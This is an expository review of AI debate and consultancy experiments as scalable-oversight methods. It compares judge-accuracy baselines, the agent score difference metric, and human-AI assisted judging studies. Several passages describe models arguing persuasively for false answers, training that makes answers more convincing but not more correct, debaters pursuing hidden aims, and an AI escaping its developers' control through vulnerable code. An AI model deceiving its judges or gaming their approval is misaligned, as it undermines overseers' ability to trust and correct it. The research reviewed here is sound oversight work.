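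The natural floor is the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and the two answers, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who reads the whole story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured both for language-model judges and used them to calculate performance gap recovered (PGR).

The floor and ceiling in this PGR are the same judge's scores without and with the story, whereas OpenAI compared a small model with a larger one. A PGR of 1 here means the judge did as well after the debate as after reading the story. It does not show that debate would help a judge who had the story but could not understand it.

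A gap in access is also easier to close than a gap in ability, because the experimenter can simply give the judge the text. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, every judge did best with the full text, including Gemma 7B, the weakest.

Khan and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from the quotations. A GPT-4-Turbo judge did worst when the debaters could only argue, better when they could argue and quote, and best when they could only quote. Debate therefore seems to have helped this judge largely by supplying evidence from the hidden story.

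### Accuracy in the four studies

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the same reading test but trained their debaters to win. The table compares their results with those of the other three studies. All the questions have two options, and all the consultancies are random, with the consultant arguing for the wrong answer half the time. A dash means the study gives no measured figure, and "chart" means most figures appear only in charts.

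| Study | Debaters / judges | No text | Consultancy | Debate | Full text | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People / people | – | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) | – |
| Same study | GPT-4 / people | – | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo / people | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (borrowed) | – |
| Same study | GPT-4-Turbo / GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 0.62 |
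| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro / four models | chart | chart | chart | chart | – |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained Llama 3 8B / trained GPT-4-Turbo | – | 68% | 77% | – | – |

Only the GPT-4-Turbo judge has published figures for both a measured floor and a measured ceiling. Debate recovered 62% of the gap between them, and consultancy recovered 13%. On a set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues reported that debate recovered about 60%.

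Khan and colleagues took their 89% ceiling for human judges from QuALITY. They expected the true figure to be higher, because they had kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly. Debate recovers 0.97 of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, but only 0.70 if it is 100%. When the researchers pooled several people's judgments on each debate, weighted by confidence, accuracy reached 95% to 98%, above the 89% ceiling.

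The human floor is also imperfect, because Khan and colleagues measured unaided accuracy on a separate set of 24 questions, while the main test used 47. They used separate questions because people could not answer the same question twice as if it were new. Some of the difference between 60% and 88% may therefore come from the questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* did not test unaided judges. Its judges stated their confidence before each debate, and in 91% of debates they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so their unaided accuracy was probably close to 50%. The ceiling of 92.5% comes from a survey in which debaters rated about 10% of the official answers ambiguous and 3% wrong. The researchers counted each ambiguous answer as half correct. The ceiling therefore estimates how reliable the answer key is, and nobody measured how accurate these judges would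 have been if they had read the story.

Consultancy is also an unstable baseline because it gets worse when the consultant gets better at deceiving. Replacing GPT-4 with experienced human debaters raised accuracy after debate from 78% to 84% and lowered accuracy after consultancy from 80% to 74%. Debate went from 2 points behind consultancy to 10 points ahead, and half of that change came from the drop in consultancy accuracy. The samples were small (76 to 154 sessions per condition), and the 10-point lead was only just statistically significant.

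Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they made GPT-4-Turbo and other models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge would find most convincing. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The difference in judge accuracy between debate and consultancy can therefore be a poor measure of how well debate worked. The difference was 22 points with a model as judge and 10 points with people, although people judged debates much more accurately than the model did.

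### A judge who always believes the consultant

Let *q* be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts a right answer, and *b* the probability that the judge accepts a wrong one. With two options, a judge who rejects the wrong answer has picked the right one, so

accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − b)

For a judge who always believes the consultant, *a* and *b* are both 1, and accuracy equals *q*. This judge scores 50% in random consultancy, but 90% in open consultancy if the consultant chooses the right side 90% of the time. The next table adds a more careful judge and an invented debate result:

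| | Sides assigned at random (q = 0.5) | Consultant chooses and is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who always believes the consultant | 50% | 90% |
| Judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 75% | 87% |
| Judge after a debate | 80% | 80% |

A debate always includes an advocate for each answer, so its score stays at 80%. Compared with the judge who believes everything, debate scores 30 points higher in the first column and 10 points lower in the second. The change is even larger on a normalized scale. With this judge's consultancy score as the floor and 95% as the ceiling, debate gets 0.67 with random consultancy and −2.0 with open consultancy.

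The careful judge is 25 points more accurate than the believer when the consultant's side is assigned at random, but 3 points less accurate in open consultancy, where the consultant chooses. There, rejecting a tenth of the consultant's right answers lowers the judge's accuracy by 9 points, and catching 60% of the few wrong ones raises it by only 6. A judge who checks nothing can therefore be more accurate than one who checks carefully.

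Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make this objection with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. In a sample of grade-school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have scored well without any oversight. They also consider random consultancy too weak a baseline, since beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. They propose instead the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much higher a model scores by arguing for the truth.

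The formula helps explain why the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study scored only 54% after consultancy. According to Arnesen and colleagues, this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If half the consultants are wrong, a judge that agrees with 90% of them must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers and cannot score above 60%. For this judge, much of debate's advantage over consultancy could come from the judge's tendency to agree with consultants.

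The formula also gives a rough estimate of how the human results would change if consultants chose their sides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if consultants were assigned right and wrong answers equally often, judges must have accepted about 88% of the right ones. With a consultant who is right 90% of the time, the same judges would score about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate. The two protocols would tie if the consultant were right about 86% of the time. These estimates assume that judges would behave the same way, but judges who knew that a consultant was usually right would probably trust the consultant more.

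Assigning sides at random is still useful because it makes both answers equally likely, as in a debate, and tests what happens when a model argues for something false. Open consultancy is closer to how people use models today. Studies can serve both purposes by reporting the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants, which lets readers calculate the result for any *q*.

### Open debate and open consultancy

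Kenton and colleagues reported these separate accuracies in 2024. For open consultancy, they reused the existing sessions in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had argued for the answer it would have given by itself. That answer was right for 88% of questions on tasks with a hidden text, 84% on text tasks with nothing hidden, and 71% on questions about images, so a judge who always agreed would have had the same scores.

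In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it chooses and the other must oppose it. The judges followed the first debater's choice less often than a consultant's. They were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the choice was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong, because an opponent argued against it.

On tasks with a hidden text, overall accuracy was higher in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy. Debate had beaten random consultancy on every type of task, so letting the model choose its side removed or reversed debate's lead.

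Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate on the questions the model got wrong. These questions count little toward overall accuracy because the model makes few mistakes, but they are where supervision is most needed. If a judge rewards wrong answers during training, the model may learn to repeat them. But a judge who often rejects right answers also gives a poor training signal, so the judge's separate accuracies on questions the model got right and wrong do not show which protocol would train a better model.

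Wrong answers were also harder to detect in open consultancy than in random consultancy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model tends to choose the wrong side on difficult questions, whereas random assignment also makes it defend wrong answers to easy ones. The value of *b* therefore depends on how the experiment assigns sides, and the simple formula probably makes open consultancy look slightly better than it is.

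### One-sided arguments from both sides

In a debate, unlike in a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, can compare the two cases, and sees the debaters respond to each other. Arnesen and colleagues used two further baselines to separate these differences.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for one answer and, separately, a consultant for the other, and the researchers average the two verdicts. This can correct for a judge who is too trusting. Suppose the judge is 80% sure of the right answer after hearing the consultant for it, but 70% sure of the wrong answer after hearing the other consultant. The judge believes each consultant in turn, so its separate verdicts are right half the time. Averaging them gives the right answer a probability of 55%, the mean of 80% and 30%, so the combined verdict is correct.

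In double consultancy, the judge reads both sides' arguments before making a single decision. It differs from debate only in that neither side has seen the other's arguments, so neither can refute them.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A case for each answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Both cases side by side |
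| Debate | 77% | Replies to the other side, and debaters trained for debate |

The judge was 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but only 2 points more accurate than with double consultancy. The 2-point difference does not isolate the effect of refutation, because the debaters had been trained to win debates and the consultants to win single consultancies. Accuracy was the same in one-turn debates, where neither debater could reply, as in two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet influence the judge's decisions much, although it was central to the original argument for debate.

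The effect may be larger on difficult questions than the average suggests. The debater model alone answered 66% of the questions correctly. On these, debate scored 82.5% and double consultancy 82.2%. On the questions it got wrong, the scores were 65.7% and 62.0%. The paper does not test whether this difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but it would make sense for an opponent to help most where the model is mistaken.

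The judge also became 4 points more accurate as the debaters learned to win, but its accuracy did not improve as the consultants learned to win, even when it read both consultants together. The accuracies in the table are averages over several stages of training, so they do not show this trend.

Arnesen and colleagues took care to make single consultancy a fair baseline. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge had agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so they trained the judge on people's verdicts until its confidence better matched its accuracy. They did not report the judge's accuracy without arguments or with the full story, so readers can't tell how much of the possible improvement the 9-point lead represents.

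### Tasks with nothing hidden

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning or knowledge. Khan and colleagues tried this setup before settling on stories that only the debaters could read. When the same model served as debaters and judge, debate did worse than the best ordinary prompting method on nine of ten benchmarks. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did no better on general-knowledge questions with a GPT-4 debate to read than it did alone.

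Kenton and colleagues tested five text tasks of this kind, including math, logic and science questions, and one with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro always supplied the arguments. Debate again beat random consultancy, but the comparison with the unaided judge on the text tasks depended on which model was judging:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
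| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. The two judges in between are the most relevant to oversight, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. On the image questions, debate was not significantly better or worse than answering alone. Kenton and colleagues think the judges may have been at a disadvantage in debates because developers usually train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge arguments.

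Without a hidden text, there is no full-text score to use as a ceiling, but the debaters' own accuracy could take its place. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 84% of the text questions correctly, so a weaker judge who reached 84% would do as well as one who copied the stronger model's answers. This ceiling would measure a difference in ability, unlike the one for the hidden stories, and a judge who caught some of the debaters' mistakes could exceed it.

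### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments mostly confirm debate's advantage over random consultancy for human judges. Results for model judges remain mixed, even with much more capable models.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and compared debate with two baselines, their first answers and consultancy (one-sided advice). Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges in the debate group finished 10.1 points ahead but had started 1.8 points ahead, so they gained 8.3 points relative to the consultancy group.

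In the October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges assigned to debates started 10 percentage points behind those assigned to consultancies and finished 8.9 points ahead, so they gained about 19 points more. The 8.9-point lead does not account for the debate group's worse start, but the 19-point difference may overstate the benefit of debate because that group started at 41.3% on two-option questions. Guessing at random would have raised its score to 50% on average, which is more than half of the way to the 57.6% it reached. With around 100 people in each group, the standard error of the 8.9-point lead would be about 7 points.

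Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing and no text hidden. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debates and from 84% to 77% after consultancy. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The unaided score is hard to beat when judges already know most of the answers, and some of these judges were more accurate before they heard any arguments.

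*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and defended it. In debates, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge with access to the problem and the solution then decided whether the solution was correct.

They avoided the problem of the judge who always agrees by using a different score, macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines how often the judge was right when giving that verdict with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 90% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts them all, accuracy is 90%, but F1 is 0.95 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is only 0.47.

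Debate beat open consultancy with three of five model pairs and made no significant difference with the other two. On the logic puzzles, the gains were 14.0 points with Google's Gemini models and 15.7 with Claude models. On programming, the Qwen pair that benefited gained 14.0 points with one set of judge instructions and 7.3 with a simpler set. The simpler instructions improved the consultancy score and left the debate score almost unchanged, so about half of the original gain came from a poor baseline prompt.

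According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's score, so accepting the critic's verdict without any judge would have worked about as well. The critic's score is a useful reference here because it shows how much the judge could gain by copying the critic.

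Elasky and colleagues also added a second consultant on the programming problems, to check whether debate was ahead only because it used more computing power. Debate stayed ahead. In Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy, by contrast, the two consultants always argued for opposite answers. In both studies, later rounds of argument added little to the judge's accuracy.

More rounds may matter during training. In their August 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and compared three versions: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a reply. Each added speech improved the trained model's accuracy. With the reply, the model trained by the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained by the normal judge with a critique but no reply.

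## Agent score difference: measuring the reward for honesty without a ceiling

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target for a protocol that developers might use in training. A model in training learns from its reward, so they instead propose the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much more reward the model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

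In OpenTrust, an imaginary protocol, the judge always believes the model, so it is accurate only as long as the model is truthful. It would believe wrong answers too, so its verdicts give the model no reason to stay truthful. Roger (2024) had made a similar point about training in *Open Consultancy*. If the judge always trusts the expert, the expert gets the maximum reward every time, and further training cannot change its behavior.

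### Two runs for each question

To calculate ASD, the researchers run the protocol twice on each question. In one run, the model (the agent) argues for the true answer, and *a* is the probability the judge then gives that answer. In the other, the agent argues for the false answer, and *b* is the probability the judge gives the false answer. Then

ASD = log a − log b

In the paper's example, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, so ASD is log(0.8 / 0.6), or 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. In the second conversation, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.4.

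If the judge always picks the answer it considers more likely, it is right in the first run and wrong in the second. The judge would therefore be 50% accurate in random consultancy, where the agent argues for each side equally often. ASD is still positive because the agent scores higher when it tells the truth. If the agent learned to tell the truth every time, this judge would be 100% accurate.

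An OpenTrust judge has an ASD of 0, because *a* and *b* are both 1. A judge who ignores the arguments and always answers 50% also gets 0. A negative value means that the agent scores higher by lying than by telling the truth.

Roger's case for letting experts choose their side depends on the same comparison, because the approach works only if the expert can argue more convincingly for the truth. Akbir Khan replied that there is no reason to expect this in consultancy, where a non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and an equally plausible one that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two arguments.

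In a simultaneous debate, both debaters speak at once. If they are copies of one model, the two runs are identical, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the agent. So *b* is 1 − *a*, and ASD is the log-odds the judge gives the true answer. This differs from accuracy, because a judge who gives every true answer 51% is always right but has an ASD of only 0.04.

### Brier scores and the link to judge accuracy

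Logarithms cause trouble when the judge is very sure. If *a* is 0, the log score is minus infinity, and even a small *a* can dominate an average. A question with an *a* of 0.001 and a *b* of 0.999 has an ASD of −6.9, which cancels 24 questions like the one in the example. In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use Brier scores, which measure squared errors and cannot become infinite:

ASD = −[(a − 1)² + b²] + [a² + (b − 1)²] = 2(a − b)

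The Brier version of ASD ranges from −2 to 2. The example scores 0.4, so the extreme question cancels out only five questions like it. The log and Brier versions can also rank protocols differently. When *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, ASD is 0.69 with log scores, well above the example's 0.29, but only 0.2 with Brier scores, half the example's 0.4.

The Brier formula is closer to judge accuracy than the paper's argument suggests. If the agent argues for each side equally often, the judge gives the true answer an average probability of

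½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ASD / 4

Brier ASD is therefore the average probability that the judge assigns to the truth in random consultancy, rescaled. Random assignment would also have revealed the flaw in OpenTrust, because its judge would be right only half the time. The example is a good argument against measuring accuracy when models choose their own side, but a weaker one against judge accuracy in general.

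### The experiment on grade-school math

The paper includes a small demonstration with models from 2024. The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong answer to each. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. The five agent configurations were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

The judge never had a calculator, which was meant to give some agents an advantage that did not depend on a hidden text. But because agents could have calculators, the instructions for writing wrong answers asked for conceptual mistakes rather than arithmetic errors, so the advantage was probably small.

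The simplest protocol lets the judge answer alone and rewards the agent for agreeing. In what the paper calls Propaganda, the judge reads one argument for one side, which roughly imitates training on human ratings. Consultancy adds questions from the judge. The researchers tried four versions each of consultancy and debate, varying the number of turns and the speaking order.

| Protocol | ASD (Brier) | Average probability for the truth, sides assigned equally | Expected judge score |
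|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 1.235 | 0.81 | −0.238 |
| Single argument | 1.229 | 0.81 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.57 to 0.59 | −0.629 to −0.545 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.84 to 0.86 | −0.158 to −0.142 |

The middle column shows the result of applying the formula above to the reported ASDs. Expected judge score combines the judge's Brier scores from the two runs, and a perfect score is 0.

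Every version of debate beat the unaided judge, but only by 0.13 to 0.19, or three to five percentage points of probability. With 100 questions, the standard error of the unaided judge's ASD could be as high as 0.16. Comparing protocols on the same questions removes some of that uncertainty, but the four versions also share their questions and agents, so their results are not independent. Neither extra turns nor the order of speaking made a significant difference.

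Consultancy scored about 0.9 below the unaided judge, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions did not cause a similar drop. But the agents' instructions also differed. Consultants were told that it did not matter whether their answer or their arguments were correct. Agents giving a single argument received the debaters' prompt and so were told that an opponent would argue the other side, which may have made them more careful.

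The same three researchers had found a less favorable result for debate a year earlier in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024). They measured judge accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions with four judges and seven debaters. Debate only slightly beat consultancy and did not consistently beat the unaided judge. The new metric, Brier ASD, is unlikely to explain the change because it follows the judge's average probability so closely. Different models and prompts are more plausible reasons.

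### Expected agent score and stronger models

An ASD measured today applies to today's models. To estimate what would happen with better ones, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also calculate an expected agent score (EAS), which is meant to measure how good an agent is at persuading the judge:

EAS = q · log a + (1 − q) · log b

Here *q* is how often the agent argues for the truth. It could be fixed at one half, as in random consultancy, but the researchers let it depend on the incentive:

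q = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

A small β describes an agent that responds strongly to reward. With an ASD of 0.29, the agent tells the truth 57% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 0.1. Expected judge score uses the same probability *q* to weight the judge's results in the two runs. If the judge is scored on accuracy, the judge in the earlier example, who is right in one run and wrong in the other, has an expected score of 57% or 95% for these two values of β. The experiment set β to 1, but nobody has measured how strongly a real model would respond.

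The researchers then plotted ASD against EAS for their agents. They reason that if more persuasive agents have a higher ASD, a protocol may keep rewarding honesty as models improve, though they stress that this is not guaranteed. The slopes ranged from 0.7 to 2.0 for debate, and from −7.2 to 6.8 for consultancy, with no significant trend.

These slopes are weak evidence because they come from only five agents. The single argument had the steepest slope, 12.1, so extrapolating the lines would imply that one-sided persuasion soon overtakes debate at rewarding honesty. The lines also cannot continue for long, because Brier ASD cannot exceed 2.

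In simultaneous debate, EAS measures how decisive the judge is rather than how able the debaters are. The formula assumes that the agent usually argues for the side the judge prefers, so a judge who gives the true answer 90% probability and one who gives it 10% produce the same EAS, although one rewards honesty and the other punishes it. When a judge is usually right, being more decisive also raises ASD, so the slope could be positive even if better debaters gave the truth no advantage.

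Other results are less encouraging. Panickssery and colleagues did not find that more persuasive debaters tended to make judges more accurate on the same kind of math problems. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate was the most successful of the four, but all of them did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Models that lie on request

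Measuring ASD requires a convincing case for the false answer, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tell a model to argue for it. They acknowledge that this works only if current models can imitate a misaligned model reasonably well. A model that argues badly for falsehoods makes *b* too low and ASD too high. If practice at persuasion raised *b* from 0.6 to 0.85 in the paper's example, ASD would fall from 0.29 to −0.06, and the model would score slightly higher by lying than by being honest.

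Training can cause such a drop. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on GSM8K to give answers that it would accept as a judge. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after, but about 96% of right answers both times. The difference between the two rates fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The model had to answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The problem was much smaller when the model could reason first.

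The experiment also fixes the false answer in advance. A deceptive model could choose whichever falsehood was easiest to defend, so an ASD based on one prepared answer may overstate the reward for honesty.

Other researchers do not seem to have adopted agent score difference (ASD), but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) turned to a similar metric after a dispute over macro-F1, their metric in *When does debate help a weak judge*. In a reply to the paper, Julian Michael pointed out that macro-F1 favors judges who give both verdicts equally often. When half the solutions are correct, a judge who says "correct" at random half the time scores 0.50, and one who says it at random 90% of the time scores about 0.40, although neither can tell which solutions are correct.

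Elasky and colleagues responded with Youden's J, the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect ones. J is 0 for both random judges and for a judge who always agrees, even though always agreeing with Claude Opus 4.6 on the study's logic puzzles would give an accuracy of 60.8%. For a judge who gives firm verdicts, J is *a* − *b*, half of Brier ASD. In all five settings where debate had helped, it still beat consultancy on J, by about 0.12 to 0.29.

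J does not require the model to lie on request, because the wrong solutions are the model's own. But it compares right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others, and the wrong ones probably come from harder questions. ASD compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

### What counts as a good value

Zero has a clear meaning on the ASD scale, but higher values do not. The log version has no maximum. The Brier version has a maximum of 2, but reaching it would require a judge who fully believes every true argument and no false ones, and nobody knows how close GPT-4o-mini could come to that.

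Interpreting debate's best score of 1.423 therefore still requires a reference point. The score is 0.71 of the way from 0 to 2, but 0.25 of the way from the unaided judge's score to 2. The second fraction is closer to what debate added, because the first also includes what the judge already knew about grade-school math.

A good average can also hide questions on which an agent scores higher by lying. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5 on 90 questions, while *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.9 on ten others. The average ASD in logs is 0.42, but an agent that recognized the ten questions would score higher by lying on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst values as well as the average, because a single piece of vulnerable code could let an AI system escape its developers' control. With 100 questions, though, the lowest value would be noisy and fairly uninformative about rare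 failures.

### From incentives to answers

Rewarding honesty does not help a model that is sincerely mistaken. ASD assumes that the agent knows which answer is true, because the researchers choose the side it argues for. In training, an agent could honestly defend a wrong answer and teach the judge or itself something false.

The reverse can happen too. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, the judge rejects the truth every time, but the agent does better by telling it. The trained agent's answers might then be good even though the judge's verdicts would be useless, so Roger proposed using the side the trained agent picks as the final answer, without asking the judge again.

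In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 paper, Roger suggested a more direct test, which is to train a consultant to be as convincing as possible and check whether it learns to defend answers it believes are wrong. A stricter version would add a small reward for bad answers and check whether the pressure toward honesty outweighs it.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* uses a method that needs fewer resources. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, simulated picking the judge's favorite from up to 20 of them, and measured how often the chosen solution was correct. On programming problems, stronger selection by the judge alone made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic's objections removed this effect. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and selecting answers is not the same as training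 a model, but the test measures answer quality, which ASD does not. Arcadia Alignment also notes that answers can improve even if the judge's accuracy does not, as long as the judge's signal is informative on average.

Honesty can also involve disclosing context, as well as choosing the right side. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance. One piece of information raises the estimate to 40%, but further context would lower it to 20%. If the forecaster pays for information according to how useful it seems at the time, the seller earns log 4 (1.39) by giving only the first piece and log 2 (0.69) by giving both, so the seller has a reason to leave out the context.

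*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) identifies a related problem. Even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and how to order them, and may use that freedom to pursue hidden aims. ASD would not detect this, because it only compares the reward for arguing for the true answer with the reward for arguing for the false one.

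## Human judges assisted by an accurate model: the model alone as the baseline

A person with help from an accurate model will usually do better than a person without it, but might have done just as well by accepting every answer the model gave. As in sandwiching, an evaluation of an oversight protocol therefore needs to compare the assisted person's accuracy with both the unaided person's and the model's own. A protocol with extra steps, such as a debate, also needs a comparison with open consultancy, in which a person consults the model about the answer the model has chosen, because consultation alone could account for the whole benefit.

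According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), well-designed assistance should let people and AI together outperform either alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older systems. On average, human-AI teams beat unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better partner. Teams outperformed the stronger partner when that was the person, but did worse when it was the AI. In a 2024 trial of medical diagnosis, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

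### Questioning a model that is right three quarters of the time

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments testing whether simple protocols could improve on open consultancy. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had recorded GPT-3.5's answers beforehand and gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right.

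The judges first answered alone, then questioned the model freely, spending about seven minutes on each question. Before questioning the model, half of the judges also read two arguments it had written, one for each answer, much like a one-turn debate.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before any help | 55% |
| After a conversation | 69% |
| After both arguments and a conversation | 73% |
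| All participants after help | 71% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Recchia and colleagues expected assisted participants to beat the model, as participants had in the 2022 sandwiching experiment, but they did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.007). The group that read both arguments did not improve significantly more than the other group.

With their unaided score as the floor and the model's score as the ceiling, the participants' normalized score was 0.80. With the model's score as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling, it was −0.16. The participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answers, even though the first figure looks like a success.

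### How many errors the participants caught

Participants gave 768 answers, 192 of them to questions where the model's recorded answer was wrong. They answered 72 of these correctly, and their overall accuracy implies that they also answered about 473 of the other 576 correctly. Compared with copying the model's recorded answers, they gained 72 correct answers and lost about 103.

Participants detected an error in only some of the 72 cases. In 20, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation, despite its earlier mistake. Four participants had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant, and eight others had learned nothing useful, had already known the answer or had looked it up elsewhere. In the remaining 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, participants had caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies.

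Participants who read both arguments were more accurate when the model's recorded answer was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this analysis. The researchers show the size of the improvement only in a chart. If the two groups did equally well on the other questions, the four-point difference in overall accuracy corresponds to 16 points on the questions the model got wrong. The actual difference may be larger, because a 16-point difference between two groups of 96 would give a p-value of about 0.02, well above the reported p < 0.001.

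This improvement looks small in overall accuracy because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. A loss of just over five points on the other three quarters would have canceled a 16-point gain on that quarter.

The arguments also made people more cautious about the model. After the conversation, participants' odds on the model's answer rose about fivefold without the arguments and about threefold in the group that read both. The group that read the arguments gave less well calibrated final probabilities, because the model was right three times out of four and more confidence in it was warranted.

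### Checking the model's answers online

Seven minutes with a chatbot may be too little time to check a legal or medical answer, so the second experiment gave participants longer. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 incorrectly.

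Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Another ten people, recruited separately, did their research without seeing any AI answer.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Online research alone | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer, then online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then online research | 73% |
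| GPT-4 alone | 75% |

The one-point difference between the two main groups was not significant, and its standard error was about one point, so a large average benefit on these 48 questions is unlikely. But everyone saw the same 12 errors, and people might find other errors easier to catch. In the first of two waves of participants, the research questions lowered accuracy from 74% to 72%, but this effect disappeared in the second wave, when people earned $15 for each correct answer.

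A normalized score would be useless here because people without AI help scored only two points below GPT-4, and with ten people, the standard error of their average is almost four points.

A participant who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would get 36 questions right. A participant who caught six of GPT-4's 12 errors but wrongly rejected six correct answers would also get 36 right, despite showing some ability to find errors.

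In this experiment, participants usually became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports existing beliefs. Some participants who found no contrary evidence took that as proof that the AI was right. Confidence still rose more for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so the research had some value.

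The list of research questions made participants trust GPT-4 less when it was right, but not when it was wrong. The list's poor quality may partly explain this. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of the list's suggestions would help a non-expert find the correct answer.

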